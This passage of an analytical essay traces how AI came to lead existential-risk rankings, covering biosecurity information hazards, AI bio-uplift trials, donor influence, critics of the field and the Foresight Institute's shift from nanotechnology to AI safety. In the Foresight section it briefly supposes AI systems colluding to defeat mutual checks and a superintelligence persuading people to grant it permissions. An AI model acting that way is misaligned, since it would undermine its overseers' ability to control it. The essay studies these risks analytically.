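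Withholding details also makes recruitment harder. A student can read about an unsolved problem in AI safety, attempt it and show the result to a potential employer. In biosecurity, the student may have to earn people's trust before learning what the most important problems are. Plenty of work on vaccines, masks and disease monitoring is public and avoids much of this difficulty, which is greatest in research on the worst cases. Forum members have also warned that if specialists can't explain why they keep quiet, discussion may move to places with no rules.

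Suppression can publicise what it is meant to hide. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The dispute over the bird flu papers made them far better known than most virology papers.

These drawbacks are a reason to assess risks early. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), the biologist Kevin Esvelt discusses trials of peer review at an early stage of research. If reviewers find a danger before an experiment, there is no result to suppress. Lewis and colleagues also suggest options between silence and full publication, such as checking who asks for sensitive data. They accept that all of these options have downsides, and that obscurity protects less as biology becomes easier to do.

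### The decision to publish on mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Esvelt, publicly warned about mirror life rather than keeping quiet. Their paper in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life", was published with a technical report of about 300 pages.

Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and life consistently uses one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. The group feared that it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that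 it would be safe.

The danger is more like gray goo than a plague. An organism living in soil and water might eventually reach even isolated communities, and could also destroy the crops survivors needed. If the biology is right, the argument that some people would survive is much weaker here.

Publishing the warning created an attention hazard because it revealed that some scientists consider mirror bacteria unusually dangerous, but there were good reasons to publish. An attacker could not act on the warning soon, because making the bacteria would take years of difficult research. The people most likely to make them were respectable scientists who did not want to hurt anyone, and some of the authors had themselves been working towards it. A private message to one key researcher would not have been enough to change the aims of a whole field. The group had to persuade funders and laboratories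 in many countries before they had invested too much to stop.

Publication also exposed the argument to criticism. Scientists debated it at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and some worried that broad restrictions would hinder research on mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. A private warning would have drawn none of those objections, but it would have had little chance of becoming a rule that scientists accepted.

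The case doesn't show that biosecurity specialists should publish everything. In that case, sophisticated attackers were a distant threat and careless scientists a nearer one, but an attacker might be able to modify an existing virus much sooner.

### Pathogens as a kind of AI risk

Withholding papers works best when dangerous knowledge is scattered and hard to use. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the hardest part of a project may be practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. A language model can gather scattered facts, explain them to a beginner and help when something goes wrong. If it does that well enough, keeping one detail out of a journal provides less protection, and the company that runs the model has to decide what to withhold.

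AI companies began treating this as a practical problem in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out this danger, though neither had shown that its model could enable an attack.

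Researchers call the extra help a model gives its "uplift", and they measure it by comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. In a trial in Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored an average of 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those without it. But a written plan leaves out most of the practical work, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

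*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a larger trial, tested novices in the laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 of them to work with or without language models for eight weeks on tasks relevant to handling viruses. About 5 percent of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the group without them, not a meaningful difference. The model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is good evidence that chatbots had not turned beginners into competent virologists by the summer of 2025. It is weak evidence about people who already have some training, or about newer systems, because the models tested are now more than a year old.

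AI companies leave the most sensitive questions and answers out of their safety reports, so outsiders have the same trouble checking the results as they had with private biosecurity research. The headline results are public, but they appear in documents about AI, and a researcher who joins an AI safety team because of them may end up working on pandemic prevention.

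## Technology founders and donors as an explanation

Most of the largest gifts for research on AI risk have come from people who made their money in software, internet companies or cryptocurrency. Some critics think this helps explain why AI leads the list of existential risks. They argue that rich people from the computer industry paid for research on the danger they found easiest to imagine. This is a plausible explanation of how the field grew after 2012, but a much weaker one of how AI caught up with nanotechnology, which had happened by 2008.

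### Why software money might favour AI

Programmers learn early that a computer does what they wrote, which may not be what they meant, so they need little persuading that a powerful machine could pursue a badly specified goal. The remedy also looks familiar to them, since it consists largely of better mathematics and code. Preventing an engineered plague takes vaccine factories, hospitals and treaties, which most programmers know much less about.

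Founders of software companies have also seen a handful of young people build a product that hundreds of millions of people used within a few years. They may find a sudden leap in AI easier to believe, and be more willing to back a self-taught theorist like Yudkowsky. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, conclude from interviews and documents that effective altruists relied mainly on "entrepreneurial intuition" to judge how urgent AI safety was. One interviewee told them that the main advocates for the movement's causes had no professional background in those causes, and that "everybody is self-taught".

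In a small field, a donor can change how the risks are ranked without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten people study existential risk, and four of them rank AI first, four nanotechnology and two pathogens. A donor then pays for 30 new jobs in AI safety, and 27 of the people hired rank AI first. The share of researchers who rank AI first rises from 40 to 78 percent. The new researchers will write most of the papers and advise most of the students, who will probably share their advisers' priorities.

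### Who paid, and for what

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, was the Singularity Institute's best-known early donor. He helped pay for its public conference, the Singularity Summit, which began in 2006. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reports that he funded a $400,000 matching challenge for the institute in 2007. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* reports that he was also an adviser and launched the second summit with a party for perhaps 100 people at his San Francisco home. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts his foundation's total gifts at $1,627,000.

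Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, has given MIRI about the same amount, counting matching funds. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, and two years later he helped found the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes the dangers of AI as the Cambridge centre's main topic. Rees was more alarmed by engineered pathogens, so if that description is right, the centre's emphasis was closer to Tallinn's concern than to Rees's. This is slight evidence for the critics, since a centre may also choose a topic because it can find good researchers to work on it.

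Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna later gave the largest sums, through Open Philanthropy. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for risks from AI up to December 2021, though they note that not all of it concerned existential risk.

| Donor | Source of the money | Gifts |
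|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, Facebook | $1.6 million to MIRI, including its years as the Singularity Institute |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | $1.6 million to MIRI; co-founder of the Cambridge and Boston institutes |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| Vitalik Buterin | The cryptocurrency Ethereum | $5.4 million to MIRI; support for a $25 million programme at the Future of Life Institute |
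| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook | $196 million for AI risk through Open Philanthropy, to December 2021 |

Open Philanthropy's total is more than four times the rest of the table combined. The donors probably did not reach their views independently. Thiel is connected to Musk through PayPal and to Moskovitz through Facebook, and most of the donors backed the same few organisations. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers.

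### What the critics argue

Cremer and Kemp, who both work on existential risk, object to what they call the field's "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being in the universe. Few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent were men. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous for such a narrow group to decide which risks humanity should take, especially when the group's backers include people who may be adding to those risks.

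They also argue that the usual method, which is to ask whether a single hazard could kill everyone, favours speculative dangers. Climate scientists have a lot of data, which limits the scenarios they can propose, but nobody has data on a superintelligence, so it is easy to imagine one that leaves no survivors. Cremer and Kemp conclude that rankings of hazards made this way will partly reflect the researchers' preferences and imagination.

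That is a good criticism of ranking AI far above climate change, but it applies equally to nanotechnology, since nobody had data on assemblers either. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which Cremer and Kemp treat as a founding text of the techno-utopian approach, ranked nanotechnology first. The approach stayed much the same while the ranking changed, so the approach alone can't explain the change.

Cremer and Kemp's point about technological determinism, the belief that people can't stop a technology from arriving, better distinguishes the two. They complain that Ord considers AI the greatest risk yet recommends research on making it safe instead of delaying or stopping it. They think bans deserve more attention, and cite a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on using the weather as a weapon. A donor who assumes that nobody can stop a technology can only pay to make it safer. By 2015,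 AI had a technical safety research programme but molecular manufacturing did not.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the critical history with Beard, give more weight to ideology. Their term TESCREAL, which Torres explains in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI with very broad abilities, or AGI) to these movements and ultimately to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that AI companies use talk of "safety" and benefit to humanity to evade responsibility for harm the companies are already doing.

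Gebru and Torres mainly explain why people want to build artificial general intelligence, not why they rank its dangers above those of nanotechnology. The Extropians, who are part of the TESCREAL bundle, argued about molecular assemblers as readily as about AI. A critic could combine the two explanations by arguing that the shared ideology produced a short list of exotic dangers and donors chose among them. This is more convincing than either explanation alone, but it still relies mainly on the donors to explain why superintelligence ranked first.

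A third group of critics studies how the community produces and spreads its beliefs. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, find a forum, take its career advice, and end up at an AI company reading safety papers posted on the same forum. Each step is reasonable, but at each one the student hears mostly from people who already think AI is the most important problem.

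Ahmed and colleagues also describe how the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the community in 2022 through the Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community, which by then did not depend on any single donor, carried on without it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns about "monoculture" based on its study, because a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation may stop noticing its own mistakes. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their evidence in a form that outsiders can check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

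### Does the explanation fit the history?

Training in computing doesn't seem to make people fear AI in particular, since some computer scientists worried about nanotechnology too. Joy, the chief scientist of a computer company, feared it as well as robots, and Merkle, who designed safeguards against runaway replicators, was already known for his work in cryptography. An assembler is a programmable machine that can copy its own instructions, so a programmer can picture it at least as easily as a superintelligence. The critics can reply that AI research seemed slow in 2000, and that people from computing worried about whichever programmable technology looked closest. That may be right, but then progress in AI explains the new ranking of risks, and a background in computing explains only who responded to that progress quickly.

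Training in computing didn't make most AI researchers worry either. One computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he worked on AI safety, he would lose funding and couldn't support as many students. A graduate student had rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to contradict what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how to value people who don't yet exist. Critics could fairly cite his story, since a moral theory persuaded him after his technical knowledge had made him sceptical.

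Nanotechnology had technology donors too. At a fundraiser in December 2010, Thiel offered to match gifts to eight organisations, including the Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute. He would match up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation, according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*. With about 200 guests, he would have paid each at most about $200,000. The critics answer that matching gifts equally at one fundraiser doesn't show that he supported the organisations equally over the years. His foundation gave MIRI $1.6 million, about eight times the most that either institute could have received from him through the fundraiser.

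The same funders also paid for work on pathogens. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $99 million to biosecurity, half as much as to AI, and the gap later widened. AI's lead is consistent with donors simply funding what they understood. But in that case nanotechnology should have come second and pathogens third, because programmable machines are closer to software than vaccines are. Open Philanthropy instead passed over nanotechnology.

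The most serious problem with this explanation is timing. Respondents to the Oxford survey of July 2008 already rated AI as great a risk as nanotechnology weapons, more than six years before Musk's gift and before any of Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky had come to see AI as the greater danger by about 2003, when his institute was tiny.

Early donations may have been necessary for AI's rise, since a few hundred thousand dollars can keep a small organisation alive, but they may not be the reason it overtook nanotechnology. Brian Atkins, who had made money on the internet, paid for the Singularity Institute's first years. The Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 within an Oxford school endowed by James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and lecturing about computers. These gifts probably helped people think about AI full time. But the Foresight Institute had been raising money for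 nanotechnology since 1986, so AI's supporters did not start with an obvious financial advantage.

Donors also may not have got the opinions they wanted. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, includes a transcript of an Oxford talk in which Thiel expressed disappointment. He remembered backing an "accelerationist" institute that wanted faster progress, but by 2015 he felt that it had turned into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp" and then become almost Luddite. By Yudkowsky's own account, he had given up on rushing before Thiel paid for the first summit, so Thiel seems to have misunderstood what he was funding. Still, a gift can help a view spread even if the donor dislikes it, so the critics' case doesn't depend on donors dictating conclusions.

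Open Philanthropy's funding history partly supports each side. In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the Singularity Institute, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. His reason was that few people who should have been better able to judge than he was had endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. His organisation still ranked biosecurity first in early 2015. Moskovitz was a software billionaire throughout, so his background can't explain why the priority changed when it did.

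But the way Karnofsky changed his mind supports the critics. Taillandier and colleagues quote his later conclusion that no academic field had the relevant expertise on advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He may well have been right, but this meant a major funder judged the importance of AI risk partly by consulting the people who had argued for it. He also talked to AI researchers outside the community, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

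Donors explain the size of AI's lead after 2015 much better than they explain how AI caught up with nanotechnology and engineered pathogens. They probably also helped make nanotechnology's decline permanent, because hardly anyone received funding to argue that the field still deserved attention.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 AI scientists, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not claim that AI was the greatest of these risks, and they did not mention nanotechnology.

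The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. Neither had built his career in the existential risk community or owed his fame to its donors. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Scientists rarely gain much by warning that their life's work might contribute to human extinction, so their warnings count for more than those of someone whose job depends on the risk being real.

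The critics have several answers. Hinton and Bengio are computer scientists, so they may also find AI unusually vivid. They weren't complete outsiders either, since Open Philanthropy had granted $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in Montreal in 2017 and had also funded the Center for AI Safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, and their companies might benefit if the public thinks their products are enormously powerful, or if strict rules keep out smaller competitors. Gebru and Torres would see these executives' signatures as another attempt to use safety to avoid questions about present harm.

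The commercial motive is a good reason to discount the executives' signatures, but it doesn't fit Hinton, who had just resigned. The grant is weak evidence against Bengio, because he didn't become publicly alarmed about extinction until 2023, about six years after the grant and after the release of ChatGPT. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with both men for the same line of research, but he rejects their fears, so experts on neural networks can evidently reach either conclusion.

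None of this can explain how AI reached the top of the list, because it had done so years earlier. But the endorsements are relevant to whether the community was right.

### A belief's origin and its truth

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe anything about chemistry, but experiments later supported the ring. In the same way, AI could be the greatest existential risk even if every researcher first became interested in it because a software millionaire funded the work. Cremer and Kemp accept this, writing that knowing a view is unrepresentative doesn't show whether it is right.

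Why people hold a belief affects how much weight others should give to their holding it. Suppose Anna thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI is the greatest risk, and then learns that a community of researchers ranks it first. If the researchers are twice as likely to rank AI first when it is the greatest risk as when it isn't, her odds move from 1:2 to 1:1, and she should now think it 50 percent likely. If their donors' preferences would have led them to rank AI first either way, their ranking is not evidence either way, and she should stay at one in three. She has no reason to go lower, because showing that a belief is biased removes some of the evidence for it but isn't evidence against it.

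A reader could ignore the researchers' opinions and judge their arguments directly. This works less well for extinction than for benzene, where anyone with a laboratory can check the claims. Even the best arguments about extinction depend on judgements about machines that don't exist yet, and small biases can change an estimate by a factor of ten.

Donors can also distort which arguments a reader sees by funding more researchers in one field than in another. If each researcher has a 2 percent chance a year of finding a strong new argument that their own subject is dangerous, a field with 500 people will find about ten such arguments a year, and a field with five people will find about one in a decade. Even if every argument is sound and the two dangers are equal, someone who compares the two sets of arguments will conclude that the first danger is much greater. This is probably the most important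 way donors could bias the ranking, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

The same questions apply to people who dismiss the risk. Thiel wants faster technological progress, AI companies may want fewer rules, and researchers who study AI's present harms compete with AI safety researchers for attention and money. Anyone who discounts the community's beliefs because of their origin should discount these views for the same reason.

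The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had fewer ties to the network, so their estimates are a better test. They also thought AI more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, but they put the risk from AI far lower than the AI experts did. The network may therefore have inflated the estimate of AI risk, but it probably isn't the only reason AI ranks above pathogens. The organisers didn't ask about nanotechnology, so the results don't show whether AI belongs above it too.

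## The Foresight Institute's move from nanotechnology to AI safety

In 1986, the year he published *Engines of Creation*, Drexler founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson and James Bennett to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute still exists, and in 2024 its largest single expense was AI safety. Its tax filings and accounts show when the money arrived, so it offers a closer look at whether donors changed an organisation's priorities. (Foresight Institute's *About* now names only Peterson and Drexler as founders, though Bennett is still a director.)

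### Two decades of nanotechnology

The Foresight Institute held its first nanotechnology conference in the autumn of 1989. In 1993 it began to award the Feynman Prizes, usually one a year for experiments and one for theory. Two winners, the protein designer David Baker (2004) and the chemist Fraser Stoddart (2007), later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The judges evidently recognised good chemistry early, but that is weak evidence that assemblers are feasible. Stoddart made molecules with moving parts, which are still a long way from a machine that can build another machine.

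The organisation called itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute from 2005 to 2009. It took that name after Drexler's public dispute with Smalley, and after the federal programme had begun funding other kinds of nanotechnology. In April 2010, Forrest and Peterson were still presenting it to an American standards group as a nanotechnology organisation that hoped to use molecular manufacturing for energy, health and space (*The Foresight Institute*, 2010). By then Yudkowsky had considered AI the greater danger for about seven years.

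The institute was also interested in computer security, which mattered later. In late 1997 it hosted weekly meetings on the subject at its office in Los Altos, California. The term "open source", for software whose code anyone may read and change, came out of one of these meetings.

### AI came before the AI money

Allison Duettmann joined the institute in 2015 with a master's degree from the London School of Economics, where she had focused on the philosophy of AI. In 2017 she started yearly workshops on AI strategy, which bring together researchers, policymakers and companies to discuss how the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might coordinate. From 2020 the workshops shifted towards security and cryptography.

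The tax filings in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* give the yearly revenue.

| Year | Revenue | Change at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $137,000 | – |
| 2015 | $173,000 | Duettmann joins |
| 2017 | $455,000 | AI strategy workshops begin |
| 2020 | $502,000 | Workshops turn to security |
| 2022 | $2.4 million | – |
| 2023 | $3.6 million | AI safety grants begin |
| 2024 | $9.4 million | Large cryptocurrency gifts |

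The workshops began six years before the grants, when the institute's total revenue was less than half a million dollars a year. Revenue grew almost fivefold between 2020 and 2022, also before the grants. So the institute did not take up AI in response to an offer of millions of dollars.

The Foresight Institute may still have hoped that AI would attract donors. It spent about $290,000 more than it took in from 2014 to 2016, which gave it a reason to try new subjects. It wasn't desperate for money, since it had net assets of more than $900,000 at the end of 2013. Its filings don't show what its leaders were thinking.

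### The grants and who pays for them

The AI safety grants started in August 2023 with a stated budget of $1–1.2 million a year. In a later appeal on Manifund, a website for charitable funding, the Foresight Institute reported that it had given ten projects a total of $440,000 and couldn't afford to fund 12 more applications it considered worth supporting. By late 2024 it was offering $1.5–2 million a year, and its *Request for Proposals* (2025) raised this to $4.5–5.5 million. Even the highest figure is less than 2 percent of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving gave to AI in 2025.

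Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) put the cost of the AI safety programme at $1.52 million, about 41 percent of all expenses. That fits the budget for late 2024 but not the claim in the institute's appeal, *Fund the science and technology of the future*, that the grants have totalled $2–5 million a year since August 2023. The appeal's figure may also include grants for other sciences. The audited figure is safer to use for 2024.

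At first, a recurring donation of about $1 million a year paid for the grants. The institute didn't name the donor in its Manifund appeal. In 2024 it also received $4.49 million in cryptocurrency, nearly half of that year's revenue, from donors whom it didn't identify in its accounts. They had restricted the money to AI safety and an endowment. The institute's budget grew much larger in 2025, soon after these gifts, so they probably paid for a good part of the increase.

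The donors whose names are public gave mostly for purposes other than the AI grants. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) records $1 million for Existential Hope, which promotes optimistic visions of the future. The Future of Life Institute added $290,000 that October for the same project and a related one, and Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists another $485,000. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Foresight Institute* (2026) lists $175,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2025 as general support, which the institute could spend on anything. The main backers of the AI grants are therefore anonymous, though at least some of them hold a lot of cryptocurrency.

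### Defence without a single defender

The institute's 2025 call for proposals excluded "general AI alignment research", the work of giving AI systems the right goals, because many other funders already paid for it. The institute chose four areas it considered neglected: computer security, cooperation among many AI systems, neurotechnology, and automated research and forecasting.

An old fear of central control lies behind the choice. When a dangerous technology spreads, one remedy is to put somebody in charge of it, such as a world authority that inspects every laboratory or whoever controls the first superintelligence. But that authority, person or machine could then become the main danger. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2017) opened *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* with James Madison's remark that a government must control the governed and then control itself. They looked for ways to reduce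 risk that avoid centralised "solutions". They treated security as a precondition for the rest, which makes sense because a defence doesn't protect anyone if an enemy can hack it.

The Foresight Institute had applied the same idea to nanotechnology. Its *Nanotechnology is decentralized control feasible* describes a world where so many people have molecular manufacturing that anyone who tries to seize power with it faces a well-equipped public. The institute conceded that this was the least likely of the four futures it considered.

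Decentralised defence is weak against any weapon that is easier to use than to stop. If 100 groups each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent a year. With only one group, the chance falls to 0.1 percent, but nobody can restrain that group. Gubrud, in his argument about arms races, also thought that rough equality between powers would make war more likely. For decentralised defence to work, protection must be cheap and widely available before the weapons are.

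In computer security that may be achievable. Most programs run with all of their user's permissions. Under the principle of least authority, which the institute wants grantees to put into practice, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. An AI agent that books hotels would have access only to a calendar and a payment card with a low limit, so a mistake or a hidden goal could do little damage. The call also mentions seL4, an operating system core whose developers have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. Such protections should work well against today's agents, but they are less reassuring against a superintelligence, which could try to persuade the person who grants the permissions.

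The institute funds game theory and simulations to study cooperation among many AI systems. It hopes that systems with different owners will check one another, as long as they don't collude. If five independent systems each miss a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five miss it one time in five. Since a few companies supply most of the leading models, real systems may be closer to the second case.

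The institute's neurotechnology grants return to Bostrom's exception for uploads. It hopes that emulations of human brains would share human values and could "compete against" a misaligned AI. It also supports cheaper "lo-fi" emulations, such as a model of a mouse that learns from a lifetime of video instead of a brain scan. Such a model might copy an animal's behavior without sharing its motives, a danger similar to the one Bostrom saw in half-finished emulation.

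Timing is a more serious problem. The 2025 call favoured projects with concrete results within one to three years, because the institute expects AGI soon. Yet one of its recent grants funds work towards simulating the brain of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Unless AI speeds this research up enormously, emulations will arrive too late to compete with AGI.

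In 2024, the institute added automated research, which is meant to speed up progress by having AI do safety work and improve forecasts. But tools for automating safety research may also make AI more capable.

Despite the exclusion, the institute has ties to mainstream AI safety. Its past grantees include MATS, Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has a page on Christine Peterson, which is a small sign of an older connection.

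### The hubs, and what is left of nanotechnology

In November 2025 the Foresight Institute announced two physical hubs, which it calls nodes, in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. They offer grants, desks and computing power, in response to the concentration of computing power and talent in a few places. *A Node Manager's Diary April and May*, by Royes, who manages the Berlin hub, reports that both opened on 1 April 2026. By June his hub had held talks on trustworthy AI agents and a 12-hour workshop on building them, and a local AI safety group was about to have nine desks next door. It is too early to look for research results. The institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* also lists a partner hub in Cape Town.

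The Foresight Institute's profile *Allison Duettmann* lists October 2026 as the end of her time as president and chief executive. She is now on the board, and Peterson, who helped found the institute 40 years ago, is interim president.

The institute still supports nanotechnology. It awards the Feynman Prizes, and in October 2024 it held a workshop on designing working nanomachines. Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* lists molecular nanotechnology last of the seven areas the hubs support. Another grantee, Dean Thomas of the University of Glasgow, wants automated equipment to carry out chemical experiments from a digital design. That could produce data on which reactions work, and do so much faster than chemists can by hand, but reactions in a flask wouldn't settle Smalley's question about machines that work without water.

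The institute's current call, which closes on 31 October, lists "automated nanotechnology" among the sciences that a good transition to advanced AI would make possible. It presents the field as a benefit and does not mention its dangers. The institute chooses projects partly by how much they reduce existential risk from AI. It also requires grantees to publish their code, data and results, which fits the public development of nanotechnology that Phoenix had come to favour by 2014.

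### Drexler's services

Drexler also turned to AI, at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputes the idea that a superintelligence would be a single agent with its own goal. He expected people to automate research and development task by task, until they had a large collection of AI services. One service might design proteins, another write software, and a third check the software for faults. Each would take a limited task, deliver a result and stop. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including developing better services, but none would need a lasting goal in the world.

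This closely resembles his answer to gray goo, with services that act only when asked in place of the fixed machines in a nanofactory. It also has the same limit, because people may build agents even if they don't need them.

The limit matters more for AI, because manufacturers have a commercial reason to build agents and had none to build free-living replicators. An agent that handles a whole job can be a better product than a dozen services that a customer has to connect, and AI companies already sell agents. Drexler replied that people who already had powerful services could use them to test and contain agents. That is plausible if the services come first and their operators are careful, but it leaves a good deal to solve in the institute's work on collusion.

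Drexler stayed involved in nanotechnology after he took up AI. The day before the 2024 nanomachine workshop, he took part in the institute's launch of a platform for molecular systems engineering.

### Belief, money or an added field?

A change of belief did play a part in the institute's new priorities, but it concerned when AI would arrive, not the danger of assemblers. In the 2025 call, the institute gave "shortening AGI timelines" as its reason. The 2017 paper had listed nanotechnology as a risk alongside cyberattacks and AI.

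Funding explains the scale of the institute's move to AI safety much better than it explains why the move began. At the end of 2024, donors had restricted $4.2 million of the institute's assets to particular purposes. About 82 percent of that was for AI safety and brain emulation, and 10 percent was for the Feynman Prizes. An institute that had to spend its income this way would look like an AI safety organisation whatever its staff thought about nanotechnology.

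The evidence best fits the view that the institute added a new field to its old mission. It was interested in security and decentralised power long before it made AI grants, and it brought in someone who had studied AI instead of waiting for its nanotechnologists to change their minds. AI also did not take money away from nanotechnology in absolute terms. The Feynman Prize fund holds $422,000, about three times the institute's total income in 2010.

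Since the end of 2025, the Foresight Institute has given priority to projects that use AI as their main tool, so nanotechnologists now have a better chance of getting a grant if they plan to have AI do much of the work.
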